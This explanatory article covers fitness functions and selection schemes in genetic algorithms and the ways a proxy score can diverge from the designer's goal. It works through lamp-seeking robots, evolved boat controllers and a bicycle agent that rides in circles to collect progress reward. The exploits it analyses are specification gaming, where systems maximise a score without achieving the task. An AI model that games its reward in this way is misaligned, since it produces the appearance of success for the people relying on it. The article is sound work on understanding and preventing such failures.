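# Fitness functions in genetic algorithms, and what happens when they reward a proxy instead of the goal

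## How a genetic algorithm turns a score into offspring

A genetic algorithm is a computer search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a collection of trial solutions to a problem, scores each one, lets those with higher scores leave more descendants, and makes small random changes. John Holland set out the method in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, as part of a study of how living things adapt. Most people who adopted it later wanted to use it for optimisation. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) lists uses in protein design, factory scheduling, trading and the layout of neural networks. These problems all have far too many possible answers to check one by one.

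The designer of a genetic algorithm writes the *fitness function*, the rule that scores each trial solution, rather than the solution itself. The search then improves whatever that rule measures. Often the rule cannot measure what the designer wants, or can detect it only in solutions that are already good, so the designer rewards something easier to measure that tends to accompany it. The search keeps improving this proxy even when doing so no longer brings the solutions closer to what the designer wants.

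### The loop

Whitley (1994) notes in *A genetic algorithm tutorial* that usually only two parts of a genetic algorithm depend on the problem: the encoding of a solution and the rule that scores it. The encoding is the *genome*, a string of values that specifies one solution. In the simplest case, the values are zeros and ones. Each solution is a *candidate*, which may be a robot controller, a body, a computer program or a design. The candidates that exist at one time make up the *population*, which usually numbers in the tens or hundreds.

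Vié and colleagues illustrate the steps with genomes of three bits and a score for closeness to 111, which amounts to counting the ones. Put together, their example runs like this:

1. The program generates a random population: 010, 101 and 000.
2. It evaluates each candidate. The scores are 1, 2 and 0.
3. It draws parents, with better odds for higher scores. If the odds are proportional to the score, 101 has a two-thirds chance in each draw, 010 has one third, and 000 has none. Say the draws produce 010 and 101.
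4. *Crossover* cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the ends. A cut after the first bit yields 001 and 110.
5. *Mutation* changes each bit with some small probability. Here it flips the last bit of 110, and the child becomes 111.
6. Once there are enough children, they replace the old population. One pass from evaluation to replacement is a *generation*, and the program repeats the cycle until a candidate is good enough or the time runs out.

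The program might apply crossover to 90% of the pairs and copy the rest unchanged. Whitley gives a typical mutation rate of under 1% per bit. Neither operation depends on the score, and either can damage a good genome as easily as it can improve a bad one. The program uses the score only when it draws parents, so the designer has to express everything they want from the search in one number per candidate.

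In *Evolutionary robotics*, Doncieux and colleagues (2015) divide a robot's evaluation into four steps: the program translates the genome into a controller or a body, places the robot in its surroundings, lets it act for some time, and computes a fitness score from what it did. The robot may be real or simulated, but either way the time adds up quickly. Whitley calculates that if one evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 evaluations take over a year, which is enough for only about 50 generations of 200 candidates. Designers therefore have good reason to keep trials short, use simulators, and prefer quantities that a program can measure immediately.

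### The goal, the fitness function and the proxy

Driving to a lamp is a standard exercise in evolutionary robotics, the branch of robotics that uses genetic algorithms to evolve robots and their controllers. The *goal* is what the designer wants the evolved solution to achieve, which here is reaching the lamp. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) discusses several quantities that a fitness function for this task might contain. The function could reward a controller for reaching the lamp by any means, for the time the robot spends pointing at the lamp, or for how close the robot comes to it.

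The goal is for the robot to reach the lamp. Pointing at the lamp and being close to it are *proxies*, measured quantities that are rewarded in place of the goal. They are reasonable proxies in an empty room, where a robot that faces the lamp and drives forward will reach it. But if the score counts only the time spent pointing at the lamp, a robot that turns towards it and then stands still for the rest of the trial gets the highest possible score without ever arriving. A candidate that scores high without achieving the goal is called an *exploit*. Nelson and colleagues note that rewarding closeness assumes that nearer is better, and that straight-line distance may be a poor measure in a building full of walls and corridors. A robot can be very close to the lamp but on the wrong side of a wall, and may first have to drive a long way in the opposite direction to get around it. Researchers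 use the term *deception* when higher scores lead the search away from the goal like this.

Sometimes a robot's equipment forces the designer to use a proxy. Wahde (2007), in a course chapter also called *Evolutionary robotics*, separates external fitness measures, which may use facts such as the robot's exact position, from internal ones, which use only what the robot itself can measure. When evolution runs on a physical robot without a human observer, only internal measures are normally available. A lamp-seeking robot with a light sensor and no map can measure brightness but can't detect whether it has reached the lamp, so brightness has to serve as a proxy for arrival.

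Even a direct measure of the goal covers only the conditions of the trial. If the lamp always stands in the same corner, a controller can get a full score by driving a fixed curve without using its light sensor. Wahde addressed this problem in a simulation of a cleaning robot that had to push rubbish away from the middle of an arena. The score was the mean squared distance of the objects from the centre at the end of the trial. Each controller usually faced five different starting layouts, so that it could not gain by fitting its movements to one of them. Early controllers drove in small circles and hit an object by luck. Later ones pushed objects in a zigzag, because round objects slid off the robot's round body. The best put all or nearly all the rubbish by the walls from any starting layout, so distance from the centre worked as a proxy for cleanliness in this arena.

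With several trials, the designer also has to decide how to combine the scores. Wahde gives the average and the minimum as options, and the choice can change which controller wins. A controller that scores 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0 has an average of 8 and a minimum of 0. One that scores 6 every time has a lower average but a higher minimum. If the goal is a robot that copes everywhere, the minimum is a closer measure of it.

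### Four ways to choose parents

A genetic algorithm scores each candidate independently, then uses a selection scheme to convert the scores into shares of the offspring, so a candidate's share also depends on the scores of all the others. The selection scheme sets the *selection pressure*, which is how strongly a higher score raises a candidate's expected number of offspring. Whitley calls the scoring rule the evaluation function and reserves "fitness" for the share, whereas robotics papers mostly call the scoring rule the fitness function.

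*Fitness-proportionate selection*, the scheme in Holland's original algorithm, gives each candidate a chance of being picked as a parent equal to its score divided by the sum of all scores. People usually picture this as a roulette wheel on which each candidate has a slice proportional to its score, and the program spins the wheel once for each parent it needs.

*Rank selection* sorts the candidates by score and then bases each one's chance of selection only on its rank. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) gives the linear version. With *N* candidates and ranks *r* from 0 for the worst to *N* − 1 for the best, a candidate's chance of selection in each draw is (2 − β)/*N* + 2*r*(β − 1)/(*N*(*N* − 1)). The constant β is greater than 1 and at most 2, and equals the expected number of copies of the best candidate in a full round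 of *N* draws.

*Tournament selection* draws a small group at random and makes the highest scorer in it a parent, then repeats this until there are enough parents. Larger groups favor high scorers more strongly. A weaker version draws two candidates and picks the better one only with a fixed probability, such as 75%.

*Truncation selection* keeps a fixed number of top scorers as parents and discards everyone else.

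If four candidates have scores of 8, 4, 2 and 2, the total is 16, so under proportionate selection the best candidate has an 8/16 chance in each draw, or 50%. In a two-way tournament with replacement, the program draws one candidate at random, puts it back, and draws again. The best candidate loses only if neither draw picks it, which has probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so it wins with probability 7/16, or 43.75%. The table also shows linear ranking at its strongest setting (β = 2, with the tie between the 2s broken at random) and truncation to the top two.

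| Scheme | Candidate with 8 | Candidate with 4 | Each candidate with 2 | Best candidate if its 8 becomes 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 90.9% |
| Linear ranking, β = 2 | 50% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 50% |
| Two-way tournament | 43.75% | 31.25% | 12.5% | 43.75% |
| Truncation to two | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Ranking and tournaments differ slightly here because the population is tiny. With 100 candidates, the best one has a 2% chance per draw under ranking and a 1.99% chance under tournaments. Goldberg and Deb (1991) showed in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* that the two schemes behave identically in expectation.

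The last column, where the 8 becomes 80, matters most for proxies. The scores now sum to 88, so the best candidate's chance under proportionate selection rises to 80/88, about 91%. The chances under the other schemes don't change because the candidates are still in the same order. According to the *Rank Selection* page in the documentation for the Watchmaker Framework, a software library, it makes no difference whether the fittest candidate is ten times fitter than the next or 0.001% fitter.

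Now suppose the 80 is inflated by a simulator fault or by a proxy that rewards the wrong thing. Under proportionate selection, the more the score is inflated, the more offspring the candidate gets. An expected 3.6 of the four parents are copies of this one candidate, so after one generation there is little else left to breed from. Mitchell (1999), in *Selection Methods*, describes the same effect for candidates whose high scores are accurate and calls it premature convergence, in which a few early leaders multiply so fast that exploration stops. Selection schemes based on the order of the scores cap this effect.

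Capping the advantage of a high score doesn't stop undeserved points from helping a candidate, though. Suppose one of the candidates with a 2 gains seven undeserved points, so the scores are now 9, 8, 4 and 2. Under tournaments, its chance per draw rises from 12.5% to 43.75%, the same as if it had gained seven thousand points, and the chance of the candidate with 8 drops to 31.25%. Proportionate selection would have given them 39% and 35%. So tournaments and ranking limit the effect of a huge inflation, but they can reward a slight one more than proportionate selection does, provided it is enough to take first place.

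Repeated testing also does little to stop an exploit. Mitchell notes that when scores are noisy, it can be useful to carry the best candidates into the next generation and test them again, since their score estimates become more reliable with time. This removes candidates that were merely lucky, but a robot that collects points by standing still and facing the lamp will collect them in every test.

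Designers need more than a gentle scheme, because selection also has to keep working late in a run, when all the candidates are fairly good and their scores lie close together. Adding 100 to every score in the example makes them 108, 104, 102 and 102. The best candidate's chance of being selected then falls to 26% under proportionate selection, barely above the 25% of a blind draw, but stays at 43.75% under tournaments. Goldberg and Deb worked out how long selection alone, without crossover or mutation, takes to fill a population with copies of its best member. For 256 candidates with evenly spread scores, their formulas give roughly 1,400 generations under proportionate selection and between ten and eleven under two-way tournaments.

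Another option is to repair proportionate selection, for example with sigma scaling, which measures each score in standard deviations from the population's average. In the version Mitchell describes, a candidate one standard deviation above the average gets 1.5 offspring on average. Among the four candidates, the best one then has about a 45% chance of being picked in each draw if its score is 8, and about 47% if its score is 80. No selection scheme can separate earned points from unearned ones, because that depends on the fitness function.

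### What designers choose to reward

There is no standard procedure for writing a fitness function. Doncieux and colleagues call the choice in evolutionary robotics "to a large extent ad hoc", and Nelson and colleagues describe trial and error guided by the designer's expertise. Nelson and colleagues also sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much prior knowledge of the solution each one contains, reasoning that evolution has not discovered what the designer already supplied.

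| Class | Prior knowledge | What earns the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | The controller's outputs match known correct outputs for the same inputs. | A robot learns to mimic a human trainer. |
| Behavioural | High | The robot acts in ways that the designer expects of a solution. | It turns when its front sensors register something close. |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | The robot shows a simple skill, and the designer later rewrites the rule to demand a harder one. | It moves without collisions, and later must also find the lamp. |
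| Tailored | Moderate | The robot acts in expected ways and also completes some or all of the task. | It points at the lamp and arrives there. |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | The robot does the same task in surroundings that the designer makes harder. | It finds a lamp in an open arena, and later one behind walls. |
| Competitive and co-competitive | Very low to moderate | The robot does well against other evolving robots in the same arena. | Predators chase prey while both populations evolve. |
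| Aggregate | Very low | The robot completes the whole task, by whatever means. | It leaves objects at a nest, and the score is their number at the end. |

The ordering is qualitative, and some classes span several levels. It also leaves out the knowledge that designers build in through their choice of sensors, arena and starting conditions, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge.

A *behavioural term* is a part of a fitness function that rewards how a robot does a task. In the obstacle example, the designer wants robots that avoid obstacles and believes that turning at close range will achieve this. Nelson and colleagues point out that the robots evolve to turn when their front sensors fire, not to avoid objects as such. Every behavioural term is a proxy in this way, but some build in less of the designer's solution than others. For example, a term that rewards forward commands only when the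 robot actually moves forward also discourages driving into walls, but does not specify how the robot should use its sensors to avoid them.

An *aggregate fitness function* scores only whether, or how far, the robot achieved the whole task. It doesn't prescribe a method, so it comes closest to the goal. But if the controllers are random at the start of a run and the objects are scattered through a complicated arena, almost certainly none of the controllers will carry an object to the nest. They then all score zero, and selection can't favor one over another. This is known as the bootstrap problem, and Nelson and colleagues say that it led most researchers to dismiss aggregate functions until shortly before their survey.

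Selection changes a population even when every candidate has the same score. A tournament between two candidates that both score zero picks a winner at random, and in a finite population these random picks leave some candidates with several copies and others with none. Gulayeva and colleagues study this effect, known as genetic drift or selection noise, by running selection on a flat fitness function and counting the generations until every candidate is the same. Mutation slows the loss of variety in a real run, but the population can still lose variety that the search needs before differences in score begin to guide selection.

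Behavioural terms get a search past this stage, because even a bad controller faces the lamp for a second or two and a slightly better one for longer. But they also make the designer's guess about the method part of what selection favours. Doncieux and Mouret, in *Beyond black-box optimization*, distinguish "goal refiners", which change what counts as a good solution, from "process helpers", which only assist the search. A designer who adds points for facing the lamp probably means them only to help the search, but selection acts on the total score. Suppose arrival is worth 10 points and each second of facing the lamp is worth 1, in a trial of 60 seconds. A robot that goes round a wall, faces the lamp for 15 seconds in all and arrives gets 25. A robot that stands still and faces the lamp throughout gets 60, more than twice as much, without ever arriving.

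It is hard to tell from the literature how often such trade-offs go wrong. Nelson and colleagues observe that the papers they reviewed generally report success and that most failed attempts have probably gone unpublished. Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common in their survey, which shows what designers choose and perhaps what works for simple tasks. For complex tasks, Nelson and colleagues are sceptical of both behavioural and incremental functions, and argue that these mainly optimise strategies a human had already designed.

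The survey's own proposal is to change the fitness function partway through a run. The run starts with a tailored function and keeps it until some candidates can do the whole task, even if badly. It then switches to an aggregate function and adds competition within the population, so that the task gets harder as the robots improve. This confines the designer's guesses to the first stage, but the second stage still starts with the population that the first stage selected.

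## Simulated boats scored on their heading

In *Neuro-evolving Maintain-Station Behavior for Realistically Simulated Boats* (2008), Penrod, Carr and colleagues evolved neural networks to steer a simulated boat and hold it in a fixed position beside a moving lead boat. They ran the search with three fitness functions, each of which scores the boat on its heading and its distance from the right position. The functions differ only in what counts as a good heading.

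Navies call this exercise maintaining station. It is hard to program by hand because boats accelerate slowly, turn poorly and drift, and each type of boat needs its own tuning. The following boat also has to look as if a person were driving it. *A Behavior-Based Architecture for Realistic Autonomous Ship Control* (Olenderski, Nicolescu and Louis, 2006), an earlier paper on the same simulator, Lagoon, explains why. Lagoon was meant to help train Navy conning officers, who give a ship's steering orders. Such training normally needs a person to drive each of the other boats, which is expensive, and software can replace these people only if its boats move like real traffic. The goal was therefore for the boat to keep station and to do so in a way that a human observer would find believable.

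### The setup

The boat should be at the *target point*, which moves with the lead boat. The network's six inputs encode the directions to three points spaced evenly around the target point, each 100 units from it. The inputs don't include distances or speeds, but a network could infer something about distance because the three points lie in almost the same direction when seen from far away and are 120 degrees apart when seen from the target point.

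The network has two outputs. One changes the boat's desired heading by up to 36 degrees to either side, and the other sets its desired speed from zero to full. Lagoon then calculates the rudder and throttle settings. The network also feeds the values of its eight hidden neurons back in at the next step, so earlier observations can affect its steering.

The population had 200 individuals and evolved for 500 generations under two-way tournament selection, so only the order of the scores mattered. Each individual was a single neuron rather than a whole network. The algorithm kept a separate subpopulation for each position in the network, built networks by drawing one neuron from each, and gave every neuron the score of its network. It tried each neuron in three networks per generation so that one set of poor partners would not eliminate a good neuron.

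Each evaluation lasted three minutes and began with both boats at random positions and headings in open water. In the first experiment, the lead boat travelled in a straight line at half its top speed. In the second, the program set the lead boat's speed at the start of each evaluation to a random value between 25% and 75% of its top speed. Penrod and colleagues ran both experiments with each fitness function and ten random seeds, for a total of 60 runs.

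### The three formulas

The formulas use four quantities:

- *H* is the direction of the boat's desired heading. This is the heading that the network has asked for, and the hull may still be turning towards it.
- *P* is the direction from the boat to the *projected point*, which lies 100 units ahead of the target point on the lead boat's course.
- *L* is the direction of the lead boat's course.
- *d* is the distance from the boat to the target point.

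The three directions are arrows of length 1. The dot product of two of them, such as *H·P*, is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The score at each time step is then:

- Formula 1: (1 + *H·P*) / √*d*
- Formula 2: |*H·P*| / √*d*
- Formula 3: (1 + *H·P*)(1 + *H·L*) / √*d*

In formula 1, the heading factor runs from 0 for a boat pointing directly away from the projected point to 2 for one pointing straight at it. Dividing by √*d* means the same heading scores higher when the boat is closer. Formula 2 takes the absolute value instead of adding 1, so a boat scores the same pointing directly away from the point as straight at it, and scores nothing when side-on. Formula 3 multiplies formula 1 by a second factor, also between 0 and 2, that measures how well the boat's heading matches the lead boat's course.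 All three are tailored functions in the classification by Nelson and colleagues, because they combine behavioural terms with a measure of partial success.

The program adds up the scores over the whole evaluation. No term measures speed, but a boat that arrives sooner collects high scores for longer, and one that overshoots scores less because it is further away.

"Heading" can mean pointing at a place, which *H·P* measures, or steering the same course as the lead boat, which *H·L* measures. Penrod and colleagues ranked heading above position because a boat that circles the target point looks unintelligent, while one that matches the lead boat's heading looks intelligent even if it lags some way behind. This reasoning favors matching the lead boat's course, but only formula 3 rewards that directly. The other two formulas reward pointing at the projected point and rely on that point's movement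 to turn the boat onto the right course.

For a boat on station the two meanings nearly coincide, since the projected point is straight ahead on the lead boat's course, but they differ elsewhere. A boat 100 units to the side of the target point has to steer at 45 degrees to the lead boat's course to point at the projected point, and formula 1 gives that heading its highest score. Formula 3 gives its highest score at 22.5 degrees, halfway between that heading and the lead boat's course, so it rewards a boat for starting to line up with the lead boat before it arrives.

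### What each time step is worth

The table shows the scores for a few simple cases. Every boat except the circling one is directly behind the target point, so the target point, the projected point and the lead boat's course all lie in the same direction. The circling boat's scores are averages over a lap, ignoring the lead boat's movement.

| Boat | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
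| 100 units away, pointing at the target | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 units away, pointing directly away | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 25 units away, pointing at the target | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 units away, pointing at the target | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 units away, pointing directly away | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Circling at 4 units | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

Penrod and colleagues describe distance as secondary to heading in formula 1, because a boat facing the wrong way scores zero however close it is. The boat that points directly away at 4 units does score zero, but the one circling at 4 units scores 0.5, two and a half times as much as a boat pointing straight at the target from 100 units. The circling boat gets no closer to the projected point over a full lap, so its positive and negative values of *H·P* cancel out, leaving only the 1 in the formula, which is there to keep the score from going negative. Without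 the 1, moving away would lower the score as much as moving closer raised it, which is roughly what makes a reward for progress safe.

According to the designers, the boat that lags on the right course should score higher than the circling one. Under formula 1, it does so only if it is within 16 units of the target point. The limit is about 28 units under formula 3 and about 10 under formula 2. Penrod and colleagues don't report any boats that circled, so this weakness may have been harmless in practice, perhaps because a circling boat has trouble keeping up with a moving target.

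Designers easily miss this kind of problem when they think about one moment at a time. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 experts write reward functions for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The program had to keep itself fed in a small grid world where it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Most of the experts (83%) rated how good each situation was in itself, although the program would maximise the total reward over time. One expert gave such a high reward for not being thirsty that the best strategy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Just over half wrote reward functions that failed to encode the task.

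Formula 2 looks even less promising than formula 1, because a boat 100 units from the target scores 0.1 whether it is moving toward the target or away from it. Over a whole evaluation, though, the boat moving away scores less because its distance grows. At 400 units it scores only 0.05 per step, while a boat 4 units away scores 0.5.

Penrod and colleagues nevertheless got very good results with Formula 2. They conjecture that Formula 1 penalizes fleeing boats so severely that they soon disappear from the population, while Formula 2 lets them survive long enough for a mutation to occasionally turn one into a follower. This is plausible, since a network that steers directly away from the target already responds to the right inputs. But they did not test the idea, and fitness rose at almost the same rate under all three formulas, so any benefit from keeping the fleeing boats was probably small.

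They add that selection pressure under the two formulas becomes identical once all the fleeing boats have gone, which isn't quite right because formula 2 penalizes a poor heading more. A boat 25 units away that points straight at the projected point scores 0.4 under formula 1 and 0.2 under formula 2. A boat 9 units away that points 60 degrees to the side of it scores 0.5 and 0.17, so the farther boat would win a tournament between them only under formula 2.

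### What evolved

With the scores scaled for comparison, the average fitness curves were nearly identical for all three formulas in both experiments. Penrod and colleagues then watched each evolved controller steer a boat from at least five random starting positions. In 300 starts, only one boat completely failed to find and follow the lead boat. They judged at least 70% of the boats in each experiment believable.

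Some of the others scored high but moved strangely. Several raced past the target point, stopped until it had passed them, and then raced off again. Others weaved from side to side as they followed the lead boat. These boats stayed roughly in position, but they count as exploits because they failed the second part of the goal: no one would think a human was driving them.

The formulas penalize such boats only slightly. A boat that has overshot the target point still points at the projected point further ahead, so it keeps its full heading score and loses points only for distance. Penrod and colleagues chose the projected point so that a boat slightly ahead of its station would not get an unfairly low score. The term 1/√*d* also rises steeply near the target point, so a boat that keeps passing over it gets some very high scores. Under formula 1, a boat that moves back and forth between 9 units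 behind the target point and 9 units ahead of it, at a constant speed relative to the point, averages 1.33 per time step, the same as a boat that stays 2.25 units away.

Weaving lets a boat travel fast behind a slow leader. If both boats have the same top speed and the leader travels at half of it, a follower at full speed has to zigzag at 60 degrees to the course to avoid gaining on it. Even at that angle, formula 1 gives about 75% of the full heading score, formula 3 about 56% and formula 2 about 50%.

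Penrod and colleagues suspect that the boats surged and wove because they could not control their speed precisely. The networks received no direct information about the lead boat's speed, and only about 10% of the observed behaviours suggested that a network had inferred it from successive positions. The hand-written station-keeping controller that Olenderski and colleagues built for Lagoon uses the other ship's course and speed directly, and slows down as it nears its station. Penrod and colleagues propose adding a speed sensor. That might fix the problem without any change to the fitness function, since a boat that holds steady very close to the target point outscores one that surges back and forth.

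The three formulas also produced different driving styles. Penrod and colleagues called the boats from formula 1 "strict followers". These boats approached fast, turned sharply and held their position very well, but did not arrive gracefully. The "casual followers" from formula 2 approached more slowly and in longer curves, but were more likely to struggle after arriving, and several ended up driving behind the target point or parallel to it.

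Formula 3 produced the "sensible followers", which looked best overall. Only about half of them combined precise station-keeping with a graceful approach, and the rest were good at one or the other. The formula may be part of the reason, because it gives zero to any boat that steers directly against the lead boat's course, and a boat that starts far ahead of the lead boat may have to turn back to reach its station.

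### Why the fitness curves could not rank the formulas

A perfect heading contributes a factor of 2 under formula 1, 1 under formula 2 and 4 under formula 3, so the raw scores are not comparable. Scaling the curves fits them on the same axes, but each still shows only how well the boats did by their own formula. The curves for the strict and the casual followers could look the same even though one group held its position much better. The curves also could not show believability, because no formula measured it.

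Ranking the formulas fairly requires the same measure for every boat, such as its average distance from the target point or its difference in speed from the lead boat. Booth and colleagues used a fixed measure in their grid world. They trained programs with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how many time steps the programs spent not hungry. When they changed a setting of the learning algorithm, the ranking changed almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. A ranking of the boat formulas by a fixed measure might therefore have held only for this genetic algorithm and its settings.

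Another approach is to check whether a reward function ranks behaviours the way a person does. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a coefficient that measures this agreement. A person judges which behaviour is better in each of a number of pairs. The coefficient is 1 if the reward function always puts the pairs in the same order as the person and −1 if it always reverses them, with an adjustment for ties. In a study with 11 practitioners, they picked reward functions that worked well 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient.

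As a small example using the boats in the table, suppose a person prefers following at 4 units to following at 25, following at 25 to circling at 4, and approaching from 100 units to fleeing at the same distance. Formula 1 ranks two of these pairs correctly and one incorrectly, for a coefficient of 0.33. Formula 2 ranks one correctly, one incorrectly and ties the third, for a coefficient of 0. Formula 3 ranks all three correctly and scores 1. Three hand-picked pairs prove little, and formula 3 would rank one incorrectly if the more distant follower were 30 units away instead of 25. But the comparison reveals formula 2's tie between approaching and fleeing before anyone evolves a boat.

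Penrod and colleagues judged believability themselves, by watching the boats. They report no independent judges and no fixed criteria, so the 70% figure and the descriptions of the three kinds of followers are their own impressions. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, tested a similar question more rigorously. They trained three programs to reach a destination in a video game, then had crowd-sourced judges compare videos of the programs with videos of human players. The programs reached the destination equally quickly, but a statistical test showed that the judges could tell two of them from people, but not the third.

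The program that passed had extra penalties for abrupt camera turns, hitting walls and moving too slowly, and it had finer control over its turns. Because Milani and colleagues changed the penalties and the controls together, their result doesn't show which mattered more. A similar penalty on abrupt changes of speed might have reduced the boats' stop-and-go movement, but it would also have added another behavioural term to the fitness function.

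### Scoring rescues instead of headings

*Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution* (Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues, 2026) evolves networks that control teams of rescue boats, and leaves heading out of the score. The networks output a desired speed and a relative heading, much as in Lagoon. A team's score is the number of swimmers that at least one boat came close enough to rescue, and each boat gets credit for the rescues that would not have happened without it. Early teams of four boats already rescued about 7 of 20 simulated swimmers, so scores varied enough for selection to work from the start. Training raised the average to about 17.

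Gonzalez and colleagues then tested teams of eight real boats on a river, with 40 simulated swimmers in each of three trials. The evolved teams rescued 36 to 38 swimmers within 300 seconds, compared with 36 to 40 for boats that followed a hand-designed rule. The evolved teams travelled 11% to 31% less in total but took longer to reach the last swimmers.

The boats also had to respect right-of-way rules and stay inside a marked area. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote these requirements as separate behaviours and blended them with the network's choices using fixed weights, instead of adding terms to the fitness function. This approach depends on the designer choosing the right weights. In each trial, three or four of the eight evolved boats left the area, compared with two using the hand-designed rule, because the drive towards swimmers could outweigh the behaviour meant to keep the boats inside.

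## A bicycle paid for riding toward its goal

Under the first boat formula, a boat could collect points by circling near its station, although Penrod and colleagues reported no boats that did. Ten years earlier, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had set out to make a program balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal, but an early version earned its reward by riding in circles.

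Randløv and Alstrøm used reinforcement learning, not a genetic algorithm. Reinforcement learning trains a single program, the *agent*, instead of a population of candidates, and gives it a reward at each time step. But the agent circled because of how these rewards added up, and they add up the same way when a genetic algorithm sums them over an evaluation.

### Learning to balance

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", Randløv 1998) describes the balancing stage. At each step the agent received five numbers: the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, how fast that rate was changing, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast they were turning. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to lean its weight to one side. The only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over.

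A fall is usually the result of several earlier actions, so the agent has to divide the penalty among them. It keeps a trace for each choice, which rises when the agent makes that choice and then fades exponentially. The penalty affects the most recent choices most, because their traces are largest. In the first 151 attempts, the longest ride was 7 metres. Training stopped when an agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds, which took about 500 falls on average.

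Randløv stresses that the trainer needs to know only which situations are good and which to avoid, not the right action in each one, which is also the appeal of aggregate fitness functions. This approach works for balancing because every early attempt ends in a fall, some sooner than others, so the agent always has something to learn from. A reward only for reaching a distant goal would run into the bootstrap problem, because a rider that has only learned to balance will seldom get there by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore borrowed an idea from behavioural psychology and added a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for progress, to make the goal easier to find.

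### What a circle earns

The agent got a reward whenever it made progress toward the goal. *Reward shaping* (2021), a set of study notes, explains that there was no penalty for riding away. So the agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

In a simplified version, a rider starts 100 metres from the goal and moves 1 metre per step for up to 1,000 steps. At each step it earns the cosine of its heading error, the angle between its direction of travel and the direction of the goal, or zero if the cosine is negative. Reaching the goal earns another 100 and ends the evaluation.

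A rider that goes straight to the goal earns 1 per step for 100 steps and 100 for arriving, a total of 200.

A rider that makes small circles far from the goal points in every direction equally often. Its average reward per step is the positive part of the cosine, averaged over a full turn:

(1/2π) ∫ cos θ dθ, from −π/2 to π/2, = 2/2π = 1/π ≈ 0.318

Over 1,000 steps this comes to about 318, so the rider that never arrives beats the one that goes straight there.

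The same result follows from geometry. The cosine of the heading error is very nearly how many metres closer to the goal a 1-metre step brings the rider. On each lap, the rider gets one circle diameter closer to the goal and then one diameter farther away. It is rewarded for getting one diameter closer but travels π times that distance. This ratio is the same for a circle of any size, as long as the goal lies outside it.

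Circling earns more than the direct ride after about 628 steps, so a designer who tested this reward in short trials might never notice the problem. The bonus for arriving would have to exceed 218 to make the direct ride better than 1,000 steps of circling, and about 3,080 to make it better than 10,000 steps. Whatever the size of the bonus, the rider earns the most by circling first and arriving as late as possible. With the original bonus, circling for 900 steps and then riding straight to the goal earns 286 + 100 + 100 = 486.

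A rider that could turn on the spot would score higher than one that circles, averaging 0.5 per step by riding straight toward the goal and then straight away from it. But a search will probably find circling early, because it takes only a constant turn, which a controller can produce without sensing the goal.

Circling earns nothing overall if negative cosines count too, because the losses on the outward half of each lap cancel the gains on the inward half. The direct ride still earns 200. Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward had no penalty for riding away from the goal, but they eventually got their agent to balance and ride there.

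### The same sum in a genetic algorithm

Temporal difference and evolutionary methods can work on the same problems with the same rewards. *Critical factors in the empirical performance of temporal difference and evolutionary methods* (Whiteson, Taylor and Stone, 2009) compared Sarsa (the family of methods used to train the bicycle agent) with NEAT, which evolves neural networks. Other researchers have since used NEAT to evolve controllers for simulated bicycle stunts, including wheelies and bunny hops.

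In a genetic algorithm, the circling candidate would score 318 and the direct one 200, so the circling candidate would win every tournament between them. Under proportionate selection, it would have about 1.6 times as many expected offspring.

A genetic algorithm may be even more exposed to this fault than many reinforcement learning agents, which *discount* later rewards. These agents multiply a reward *t* steps in the future by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the direct ride is worth about 100 at the start, while 1,000 steps of circling are worth only about 32 because most of their reward comes so late. With γ = 0.999, the direct ride is worth 186 and circling 201. A fitness function that adds up the rewards without discounting has γ = 1, so a late point counts as much as an early one.

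### Rewards that cancel over a loop

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which shaping rewards are safe to add. Their theorem applies to a *Markov decision process*, a system in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The designer first picks a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises from −100 at the start to 0 on arrival. The shaping reward for a step from state *s* to state *s′* is then

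*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Under the theorem, adding *F* to the original reward never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer picks. Conversely, any other addition that does more than rescale the rewards can make a worse policy look best in some system, so the designer needs to know more about the system to use one safely.

The proof of the first half rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. With γ = 1, as in a plain fitness score, the shaping rewards over *T* steps add up to

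[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_{T−1})] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the rider finishes where it started, these cancel too, so the shaping rewards for a loop of any shape add up to zero. For example, if the rider's distance from the goal goes from 100 metres to 99, 98, 99 and back to 100, the shaping rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which total 0, whereas the original rule would give the same trip 2 points.

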